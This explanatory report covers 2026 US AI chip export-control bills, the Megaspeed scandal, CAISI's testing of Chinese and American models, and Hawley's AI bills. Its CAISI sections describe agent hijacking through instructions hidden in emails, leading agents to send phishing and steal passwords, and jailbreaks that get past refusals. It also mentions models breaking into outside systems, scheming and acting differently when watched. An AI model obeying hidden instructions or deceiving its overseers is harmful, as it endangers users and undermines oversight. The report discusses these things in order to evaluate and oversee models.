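In July 2026 Roger Wicker included the Chip Security Act in his additions to the Senate's 2027 defence bill, together with the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act. Each of the three acts deals with a different way for a Chinese company to get computing power. A fourth way is to rent it abroad, which BIS restricted in November.

| How a Chinese company gets computing power | Measure against it |
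|---|---|
| Buying American chips with a licence | AI OVERWATCH Act |
| Buying smuggled chips | Chip Security Act |
| Buying chips made in China | MATCH Act, which covers the machines that make them |
| Renting chips in another country | BIS rule of November 2026, and a clause added to OVERWATCH |

The package had wide support before the autumn, but negotiators had dropped the GAIN AI Act a year earlier despite similar support. Then a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips, forced out Nvidia's chief executive for eleven days and made it much harder for anyone in Congress to side with Nvidia.

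### OVERWATCH: selling chips like weapons

Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, modelled the AI OVERWATCH Act on the law for weapons exports. Khawam explains that the version his committee approved in January 2026 sorts chips into two groups.

The first group includes Nvidia's H200 and a similar AMD chip. BIS would have to notify two committees of Congress at least 30 days (60 during the summer recess) before licensing a sale of these chips to China, Russia, Iran or another "country of concern". Congress could use that time to pass a resolution against the sale, but the president could veto it, and overriding the veto would take two thirds of both chambers. Members of Congress have introduced about 300 similar resolutions against weapons sales, and none has blocked a sale.

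The weapons law works mostly through an earlier, informal stage, in which the State Department tells the committees about a planned sale in confidence and generally waits if a senior member objects. Khawam doubts that the same practice would develop for chips, because it depends on a cooperative administration, and Mast designed the bill to restrain one that opposes the bill's purpose. The review would therefore mostly make H200 sales public and politically harder.

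The second group is chips more powerful than the H200, such as Nvidia's best Blackwell chips. BIS would have to refuse every licence for them, even in an emergency. The ban would also cover weaker chips that met the first group's threshold if they went on sale after 1 January 2026. This is meant to stop Nvidia from designing another chip to fit just under the limit, as it did with the H20.

Mast's committee also wanted to cancel the licences BIS had already granted. BIS could not issue new ones until two weeks after the administration sent Congress a strategy for keeping America's lead in AI, and it could not loosen the bill's technical limits for at least two years after that.

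The Senate version, championed by Jim Banks, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months as it stood in early December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The House committee's ban has no end date. If Trump signed the Senate version at the end of 2026, the ban could lapse in mid-2028, about half a year before he leaves office. Both versions include the 30-day review.

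The ban would change little at first, since the Trump administration already refuses to let China have Blackwell chips. Banks treats this as a selling point, and his office says the act "codifies President Trump's restrictions". The ban would matter if Trump changed his mind in a trade negotiation, which is how the H20 and the H200 became available to China.

### MATCH: the machines and the allies

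If China can't buy the best chips, it will try harder to make them, which still requires foreign equipment. When the United States restricts only its own equipment makers, Chinese factories can sometimes buy from the Dutch firm ASML or Japan's Tokyo Electron instead, and the American firms lose the sales.

The MATCH Act is meant to close that gap. Republicans Jim Risch and Pete Ricketts introduced it in the Senate with Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat. It would restrict sales and servicing of advanced chipmaking tools in China, and Faisal reports that friendly governments would have 150 days to align their own rules with it.

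These machines need regular maintenance and spare parts, so a supplier can weaken a factory years after equipping it by withholding service. Negotiators softened the part on servicing, so a company like ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools in China instead of facing an outright ban. ASML expects to earn about a fifth of its revenue there this year, which gives the Dutch government a reason to resist even the milder rule.

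The MATCH Act may be the most important of the three bills for AI safety advocates, although it has had less attention than the other two. Limiting chip sales encourages Chinese companies to use Huawei's chips, which no American system would track. If China also struggles to make chips, more of the world's AI computing power stays with companies that Washington and its allies can regulate. That helps only if those governments do regulate them, and the MATCH Act is entirely about China and contains no rules for those companies.

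### The November rule on rented chips

A Chinese developer that rents Blackwell chips in Malaysia does not import or smuggle them, so neither a ban on sales nor a location check would stop it.

BIS acted on this before Congress did, using its control over chips to control the rental of computing power. Its new rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

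The rule came a week after the Nvidia scandal broke, but BIS may well have started working on it earlier. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026), published six days before the rule took effect, reports that Chinese companies were trying to rent more Nvidia-powered capacity outside China because they feared the scandal would lead to restrictions.

Supporters still want a law because a later administration could withdraw the rule, as Trump's did with Biden's AI Diffusion Rule. A fourth bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the Commerce Department explicit tools against such rentals. Faisal reports that Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, got language on the same problem into the Senate's version of OVERWATCH.

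### January to September: support without a law

AI safety advocates backed the package from the start. When Mast introduced OVERWATCH, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* printed an endorsement from American Compass, followed directly by one from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). American Compass's chief economist, Oren Cass, warned against selling off America's advantage "for short-term profit", and ARI called AI chips strategic.

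The bill's opponents were mostly on the right. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, shared a social media post calling the bill an assault on the president's authority and added, "Correct." In the days before the committee vote, around a dozen conservative influencers, including Laura Loomer and Brad Parscale, posted similar attacks within about two days. Some of the posts used the same phrases, and two had the same typo, a lowercase L for the I in "AI". Several described the Republican chairman's bill as a Democratic scheme that would let Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, approve chip sales to China.

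Khawam reports that the publication Model Republic linked several of the accounts to a public relations firm that had run undisclosed paid campaigns before. Model Republic did not identify who had paid for this campaign, and Nvidia has not confirmed any connection. Mast blamed Nvidia anyway and accused Jensen Huang and his "paid minions" of trying to sell chips to Chinese military companies. On 21 January his committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present.

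The objection about presidential power is weaker than it sounds, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce. Khawam also cites the defence law for 1999 as a precedent. In that law, Congress moved control of commercial satellite exports from the Commerce Department to the State Department in response to worries about technology reaching China.

A more serious objection was that the bill would help Chinese chipmakers. *Say no to veto*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argued that America would lose a vital market, and the research revenue it provided, without fundamentally slowing Chinese AI. As evidence, it noted that Beijing had responded to earlier restrictions by discouraging purchases of foreign chips. But Beijing also discouraged such purchases after Washington allowed the H20 and H200 sales, so it is doubtful that permission to sell would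 have kept the market open.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee later also approved the MATCH Act. In *ARI Applauds Committee Passage of Key Bills Targeting AI Chip Exports* (Rocco), ARI's president, Brad Carson, called the vote an important step toward closing "dangerous gaps" in export controls. ARI also supported the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a separate bill against chip smuggling that the Senate passed unanimously.

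By mid-July all three bills were in Wicker's package. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, a news item on Senator Jim Banks' website, called this "a big win for China hawks". ARI also claimed it as a win and gave much the same reason. Its statement in Rocco's *Senate NDAA takes major step to strengthen AI chip export controls* praised the Senate for protecting "America's competitive edge in AI" and warned that selling China the best chips would put American leadership at risk. In a separate announcement, ARI applauded reports that the United States and China would begin talks on AI safety.

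The defence bill was in unusual trouble that summer. In the same week that the chip bills got into the Senate's version, Senate Democrats blocked it in protest at Trump's war in Iran. On 22 July the House passed its own version by only 216 votes to 212, according to Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. House Republicans had also arranged to attach a disputed voter identification bill that the Senate could not pass. For a while, a defence law to carry the chip bills looked less certain than usual. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, by Cooper and Burke (2026), compared the House's bill with a Senate bill that had still got only as far as committee.

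On 27 August three right-leaning groups asked the House's Republican leaders in a letter to keep the chip bills in the final text. The groups were American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation, which works on technology policy, and Heritage Action, the lobbying arm of the Heritage Foundation. They called the bills "urgently needed", according to *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026). No AI safety group signed the letter, which was probably sensible because Nvidia had been quick to dismiss the GAIN AI Act's supporters as "doomers".

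The White House and the technology industry, including Nvidia and AMD's trade group, still opposed the bills. In September, when Trump met Xi Jinping, Roll Call reported that Senate Democrats were doing much of the public campaigning for tougher controls. Chuck Schumer, Warren and Kim held a news conference to pressure Trump over his dealings with Xi.

### What officials suspect about Megaspeed

Megaspeed rents out computing power from data centres and was a partner of Nvidia. Reuters reports that the US government suspects Megaspeed of helping China get advanced chips in breach of American rules. American officials also suspect that Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive with whom Jensen Huang had an undisclosed relationship, was spying for China. Beijing denies that she is a spy. Jensen Huang says that, as far as he knows, Megaspeed did not divert chips to China.

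The government's delay in acting is the most revealing part of the affair for policy. Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed in May 2025, according to a government timeline cited in *Jensen Huang admits some Nvidia chips ended up in China* (Gioino, 2026). Nvidia says it stopped all sales to the company the following month.

BIS itself could have stopped the sales by putting Megaspeed on its blacklist, the Entity List, or by sending the seller an "is informed" letter, which formally tells it that sales to a certain customer need a licence. Nvidia says BIS did neither. If so, that strengthens Nvidia's defence and leaves Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary who oversees BIS, with more to explain. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, has blamed Lutnick for not blacklisting Megaspeed sooner.

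Lutnick was already in difficulty. Members of Congress had criticised the administration for refusing to blacklist dozens of other Chinese companies. The Washington Examiner's *Sen. Tim Scott calls on Lutnick and Huang to testify* also cites an Axios report that Lutnick was the only cabinet member to resist Trump's efforts to stop banned Nvidia chips from being rerouted to Chinese AI companies. If that report is right, some of the pressure for tighter enforcement came from inside the administration and began before the scandal.

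Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November. The same day Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said there was "a developing consensus in Congress" on limiting China's access to advanced chips. The Speaker has a large say in what goes into the final defence bill.

Nvidia's board brought Huang back on 23 November, which seems to have angered Congress further. Several members from both parties said his return made tighter controls more urgent, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang faces Senate hearing as both parties attack his return*. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* (2026) reported talk of a veto-proof majority. Tom Cotton called the affair "just the tip of the iceberg". He had introduced the Senate's Chip Security Act eighteen months earlier.

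Not everyone on the right was persuaded. On 17 November, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) still argued for a defence bill that would not harm the AI chip industry.

### Huang before Congress

On 1 December members and staff of two House committees questioned Huang in private for about eleven hours. He said in a prepared statement that he believed Nvidia had obeyed all export laws and had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them to China.

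Huang's position seems to have shifted during the day. Gregory Meeks, the top Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said afterwards that Huang had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, after denying it earlier. As Meeks described it, the admission was about Nvidia's chips in general and did not mention Megaspeed.

In their own summary, which Gioino cites, the committee's Republicans say Huang could not recall or did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, how much it had earned from them, what checks it had made on the company or why it had stopped selling to it. These gaps are awkward for Nvidia, which argues that it can police its own customers.

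Two days later Huang testified in public before the Senate Banking Committee and acknowledged that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the committee, opened the hearing by saying there would be "a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

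Warren, the committee's top Democrat, reached the same conclusion by a different argument. She said that "we need to rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence" and promised to fight for that in the next Congress. She then set the issue aside, saying that whatever people thought about regulating AI, she had not met one American who wanted the Chinese military to have American AI technology. Her speech is a fair summary of how the alliance works, since nearly everyone in the room agreed with her about China while limits on AI development were left for later.

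Banks used his time to return to an old dispute. He said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat the GAIN AI Act, "and now you're saying you're for it?" If Huang really had stopped opposing such measures, their supporters no longer faced their most effective opponent.

Shortly before the hearing, Scott endorsed the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which relays a Politico report. This was the most useful event for the package, since his committee handles export controls in the Senate. Faisal reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the bills and needed only Scott's approval. The committee also subpoenaed Lutnick, who agreed to testify on 17 December, according to Carter's *Senate banking committee subpoenas Howard Lutnick* (2026).

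### Where the package stands

Banks said at a defence conference that weekend that the measures were "baked into that bill", according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). Scott was a little more cautious on 7 December, saying the three bills could go with the next legislation that Congress passed and the president signed, according to EconoTimes' *Scott Seeks Nvidia Board Testimony as Lawmakers Examine How Chips Reached China* (2026).

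The compromise text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December, after both senators spoke. Both chambers still had to pass it, and Trump had to sign it.

Even supporters of the bills were unsure they would pass. Brendan Steinhauser runs the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that warns about the dangers of advanced AI. He told Marketplace on 3 December that there was up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass. He expected a bargain in which Trump got Huang back at Nvidia and Congress got more control over chip exports.

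### Did the alliance win this, or did the scandal?

By the time anyone outside the trade had heard of Megaspeed, the supporters already had three drafted bills, committee votes of 42–2 and 42–0, a place in the Senate's defence bill and support from well-known conservative groups. Without that preparation, an angry Congress would have held hearings in December but had no legislation ready to pass.

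But the GAIN AI Act had also got into the Senate's defence bill, and Nvidia and the White House still defeated it. In August 2026 they also opposed the new package, and Scott had not yet supported it. The scandal weakened Nvidia, put the Commerce Department on the defensive and gave Johnson and Scott a reason to commit themselves publicly. Scott is very unlikely to have endorsed the bills in the same week without the scandal.

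The scandal probably affected each bill differently. The Chip Security Act had unanimous committee support and matched the White House's AI Action Plan, so it had a reasonable chance anyway. OVERWATCH takes power from the president, and negotiators might well have dropped it again without the scandal. The softer servicing rule in the MATCH Act suggests ordinary bargaining mattered too.

The November election may also have helped. Democrats take over both chambers in January, and Kevin Cramer, a Republican on the Banking Committee, was already talking about "Chairman Elizabeth Warren". Opponents had some reason to accept this bill if they expected her to write the next one.

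The safety groups' contribution is difficult to separate from the hawks'. ARI endorsed all three bills and continued to back them, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic met Warren before she announced a Senate version of OVERWATCH. But hawks and their allies wrote the bills, chaired the committees and ran the investigation. There is no sign that any member's vote depended on a safety group. Strict limits on selling China the most advanced AI chips also had public support, with 57% of Americans in favour and 36% opposed in a survey that the Ronald Reagan Institute published on the day of the Senate hearing.

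## Government testing of AI models as a national security task

The chip bills in the 2027 defence package restrict chipmakers and Chinese buyers but not the companies that build AI in America. Government testing of AI models could restrict those companies too. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Biden administration founded in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, does this testing. The office stayed open after Donald Trump returned to power, but its new mandate focused more on China and did not mention AI that escapes human control.

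### Two mandates compared

The institute belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. It could not force anyone to submit a model, but in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it early access to theirs.

Testing was already partly a security task under Joe Biden. His October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security listed the dangers the institute should test for and told intelligence agencies to help protect AI companies from spies. The table compares that memorandum and the institute's earlier plans with the new mandate in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025).

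| | AI Safety Institute | CAISI, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Role with industry** | Main government contact for voluntary testing | The same |
| **Weapons and hacking** | Test whether models help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons | The same, under the heading of "demonstrable risks" |
| **Autonomy** | Test whether models can carry out malicious acts on their own, or automate the building of other dangerous models | No mention |
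| **Wider harms** | Study AI's effects on the public and set standards for identifying AI-made content | No mention |
| **Foreign models** | No specific task | Compare them with American models, track who uses them, look for back doors and foreign influence |
| **Other governments** | Work with other countries' safety institutes | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and secure American dominance of standards |

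The lack of a line on autonomy matters most to AI safety advocates. CAISI could still test for autonomy, since the mandate gives hacking and weapons only as examples of demonstrable risks. The mandate also directs CAISI to look for "covert, malicious behavior", but only in adversaries' AI systems. Such behavior is close to what safety advocates fear.

Carvao (2025), a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, saw the renaming as a move away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness.

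### Did the security argument save the office?

In February 2025 the institute looked likely to close. Its director had left, NIST staff expected mass layoffs, and Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future.

In October 2024, more than 60 companies, universities and non-profits asked Congress to make the US AI Safety Institute permanent. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) organised their letter with the Information Technology Industry Council, the trade group that later opposed ARI over the chip bills. In March 2025, Anthropic asked the White House to preserve the institute and to build up the government's ability to test both American and foreign models for security risks. OpenAI proposed "reimagining" the institute as part of a voluntary partnership that would also protect companies from state AI laws.

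CAISI's mandate closely resembles those two requests. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie gives ARI's view that the office's core mission continued because lawmakers, industry groups and the public supported it. But when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

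Nobody involved has published an account of the decision. The security argument probably helped, because it gave the administration a reason to keep an office with "safety" in its name. Industry support may have mattered just as much. Companies got free expert testing and a friendly contact in government without taking on new obligations.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 required CAISI to evaluate Chinese models and publish the results. CAISI published its first big report on 30 September. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones (three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic) on 19 benchmarks.

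The best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

CAISI also tested two kinds of attack. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something the AI agent will read, such as an email. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the leading American ones to follow such instructions. In the simulation, they sent phishing emails and stole passwords. In jailbreaking, a user words a forbidden request to get around the model's refusals. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

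On the last set of questions, which covered politics, DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models. The rates were fairly low. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for DeepSeek V3.1, against 2% to 3% for American models.

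Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Eric Hartford, a developer known for open models with the refusals removed, called the report a political attack presented as science and said it contained no evidence of back doors or spyware. He was right that it contained no evidence of back doors, though CAISI had not claimed to find any.

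Other parts of the report also deserve some suspicion. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) shows that NIST's claim that DeepSeek trailed on cost depended on a comparison with one cheap American model, GPT-5 mini. CAISI looked for Chinese state narratives but not American ones. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose weights the developer has published) can strip out its refusals, so its resistance to jailbreaks is weak evidence of what a determined criminal could do with it. The hijacking result is more useful, because hijacking affects honest businesses that choose DeepSeek to save money.

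### Later reports on Chinese models

CAISI's later reports are harder to dismiss as propaganda, because several of their findings flatter the Chinese companies.

| Model and developer | Date of report | Capability | Other findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI | December 2025 | Best Chinese model so far, but behind leading American ones | Agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English |
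| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About 8 months behind the American frontier | Cheaper than the closest American model on 5 of 7 benchmarks |
| GLM-5.2, Z.ai | July 2026 | Similar to an American model released 6 months earlier | No publicly known hijacking attack worked on it |
| Kimi K3, Moonshot AI | July 2026 | Scored 32% on a hacking benchmark, against 76% for leading American models | Never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks; the American models did in 20 |

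The eight-month figure for V4 comes from a method that psychologists use to score exams. CAISI (2026) gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model's chance of success depends only on the difference:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI fits these numbers to the results and converts the abilities to a scale like chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point lead means about 14 times the odds, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks on which V4 has an even chance. CAISI then looked for an older American model with roughly V4's ability and found GPT-5, released eight months earlier.

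DeepSeek's own benchmarks had put V4 level with American models only two months old. CAISI included tests that DeepSeek had not reported, two of which were not public, so the company had less chance to train on the answers. CAISI also committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results. This is good practice, although outsiders can't check the private tests.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) tested Chinese and American models under different conditions. CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers and reached the American ones through their developers' services. For the safeguard tests, it left the American developers' filters on, so some of the American advantage came from those filters, not the models themselves. That is a fair comparison for people who download GLM-5.2 and run it themselves, but CAISI acknowledges that customers of Z.ai's own service might get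 different results. For the capability tests, CAISI had the American filters switched off to stop the models from refusing.

GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software without an obviously criminal purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. Both findings would interest AI safety advocates as much as China hawks.

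CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, jointly tested Kimi K3. They ran only hacking tests, called the results preliminary and did not name the American models they used for comparison (Shen 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

China hawks want more of this work. The Center for a New American Security has recommended that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese model release. A Chinese introduction to the center's report, in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026), complains that all these "security threats" serve to lobby the U.S. government to suppress China. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that Chinese models can behave differently "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". If so, CAISI would need to improve its tests as well as run them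 faster.

### Testing American models

CAISI kept testing American models too. In 2025 its staff helped OpenAI find flaws that could have let an attacker take over a ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI fixed them. In spring 2026 this work seemed likely to expand, after Anthropic's Mythos Preview showed how good an American model had become at hacking. In May the Commerce Department signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

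But the office was losing influence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in April the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. The Commerce Department later deleted the part of its website that described the May agreements and gave no reason.

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary process for testing frontier models. He gave the classified tests of hacking ability to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the cybersecurity agency. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

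Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter to the White House. Budd (2026) praised CAISI for showing publicly how Chinese models compare with American ones and for helping businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". He asked the administration to let CAISI keep publishing as far as possible. The reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out in July, so either the pause did not cover Chinese models or officials made exceptions for them.

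That June the government also used export controls, the hawks' favourite tool, against an American company. It required licences for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models after researchers found ways round their safeguards. CAISI appears to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, but Transformer reports that the tests had little influence on the decision. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, later pressed the Commerce Department to help restore access.

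CAISI had about $15 million to spend in 2026, according to Transformer. The British institute had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. The safety documents released with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses that the British institute had found and none from CAISI.

By late October CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). That month Scale AI published the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISSI, a test of chemistry risks, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). In November the office still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) says that officials there had recently been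 asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about their independence.

### Proposals to give CAISI legal authority

CAISI exists at the Commerce Department's discretion, so a future secretary could close it. In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to write the office into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would raise CAISI's budget to $20 million and order a study of whether it should leave NIST or have more powers. The bill would not require companies to submit models for testing.

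A broader draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would authorise $100 million. CAISI would license private auditors, and frontier AI companies would have to hire one but could ignore the auditor's advice. The draft would block state AI laws for three years, which most Democrats rejected. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft could be a bad trade for safety advocates, because states such as California already impose duties on frontier developers and CAISI does not.

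Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed compulsory testing in a separate bill. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) describes an American AI Security Act, introduced in September, that contains mandatory requirements. As of early December 2026, Congress had passed none of these bills, and federal testing of American models remained voluntary.

### Hacking tests and loss of control

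The White House finalised its voluntary tests in August 2026, days after Anthropic disclosed that its models, like OpenAI's agents, had broken into other organisations' systems. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the tests measure how well American models can hack. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the details were still secret in September.

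A hacking test measures whether a model can break into a computer when told to. The break-ins raised the question of whether a model will do so without being told. Testers might give an agent an ordinary job with a forbidden shortcut available, see whether it takes the shortcut, and check whether it behaves better when it thinks someone is watching. The two kinds of test are related, since a model that can't hack is less dangerous even if it misbehaves. But a government that measures only hacking ability would learn how much damage a model could do and very little about how likely that damage is.

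CAISI's published work on Chinese models also doesn't test whether a model departs from its instructions on its own. The GLM-5.2 report covers general ability, hacking, hijacking and refusals, but the hijacking tests measure only whether a model obeys an attacker.

The office does have people who could run such tests, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. The AI Action Plan also told CAISI to help the Pentagon's research agency with a programme on understanding and controlling AI systems, and CAISI's unpublished tests of American models may well cover loss of control. The security argument seems to have preserved some capacity to test for that danger, but the administration has mainly requested and publicised tests of Chinese products and of hacking.

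A security mandate can be broader than this, as Britain's example shows. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, four months before Lutnick's announcement, and later funded research on keeping advanced AI under human control. In the US House, nineteen Democrats and seven Republicans launched an AI safety caucus in November 2026, citing both "loss of control over advanced systems" and threats to national security (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*).

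## Populist Republicans: separation from China and limits on frontier AI

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, wants to make the government's voluntary testing of AI models compulsory. He has also proposed a ban on nearly all American dealings with Chinese AI. Hawley belongs to his party's populist wing, which distrusts big companies, free trade and immigration. His bills offer something to both AI safety advocates and China hawks, but the ban would also make it illegal for American and Chinese scientists to work together on AI safety. Neither of his two main bills had passed by December 2026.

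### The Decoupling Act

Senator Hawley introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act on 29 January 2025, just after DeepSeek had released its cheap R1 model and American technology stocks had fallen. In his office's press release, *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, he said that American economic superiority meant "cutting China off from American ingenuity".

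The *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would impose three bans. The first would prohibit anyone from importing AI technology or intellectual property from China, or exporting any to it, starting 180 days after the bill became law. Deliberate violators would face the criminal penalties in the 2018 export control law, which include up to 20 years in prison.

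The second ban would prohibit Americans from intentionally doing AI research in China, or working on it with a Chinese university, laboratory, company or government body. They also could not send information about AI research to any of these institutions. Fines would be up to $100 million for organisations and $1 million for individuals. Violators would lose their federal contracts and grants, and could get no new federal funding for five years. The ban would also apply to green card holders, and the government could deport those convicted, because the bill would add the offence to immigration law's list of aggravated felonies.

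The third ban, on investment, is narrower than Hawley suggested in his press release. It would apply only to Chinese AI companies that helped China's military or its surveillance, or were implicated in human rights abuses. Americans could not own part of such a company or lend to it.

Gupta and Reddie (2025) point out in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* that the bill defines AI so broadly that it covers all software in existence. They also note that PyTorch, the most popular software library for building neural networks, contains code written at Chinese organisations. American developers could therefore have trouble using their standard tools legally. If an American published AI code and a Chinese laboratory downloaded it, that would count as an export.

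The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. In April 2026, Legilist's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025) listed no cosponsors and no action since the day Hawley introduced it.

### What separation would do to safety research

The research ban makes no exception for safety. If a scientist at Berkeley and one at Tsinghua University in Beijing together found a better way to tell when a model is deceiving its users, the Berkeley scientist could face a $1 million fine, even though the discovery would make both countries safer. An American who found a dangerous flaw in a Chinese model and sent its developer the details would risk the same fine. Downloading a DeepSeek model to test it would probably count as an illegal import.

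Much ordinary science would also stop. Gupta and Reddie report that 19% of American AI publications have a Chinese co-author, while 10% of Chinese AI publications have an American one. They take this as a sign that American researchers seek out such collaborations more often than Chinese researchers do.

A China hawk could reply that safety research often also makes models more useful. Training models on human feedback, for example, began partly as alignment research and later helped turn language models into popular products. This is a good reason to be careful about which research to share, but it hardly applies to warning someone about a flaw, and the hawks would give up very little by making an exception for tests and warnings.

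### Compulsory tests at the Energy Department

In September 2025, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill much closer to what safety advocates want. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Energy Department, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, would have 90 days to set up a testing programme. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

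Developers would have to take part and, if asked, hand over their code, training data and model weights. Anyone who refused could not release the model and would be fined at least $1 million a day. By contrast, CAISI's tests of American models are voluntary.

The bill would require officials to estimate how likely each model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". These incidents include loss of control, attacks on infrastructure, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries, and "scheming", which means deceiving the people who run the model. They also include serious harm to civil liberties, economic competition and "healthy labor markets". Within 360 days the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight. The department would also draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation.

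Hawley's bill mentions nationalisation but gives the government surprisingly little power over any particular model. Developers have to cooperate with the tests, but their models don't have to pass, so a company could legally release one that did terribly. The ban on release also covers only access for outsiders, so a company could go on using a dangerous model internally. Hawley called the bill "pretty modest" in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026).

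The threshold could also become outdated, because as training gets more efficient, developers can build equally capable models with fewer operations. The energy secretary could change the definition only if Congress passed a resolution approving it.

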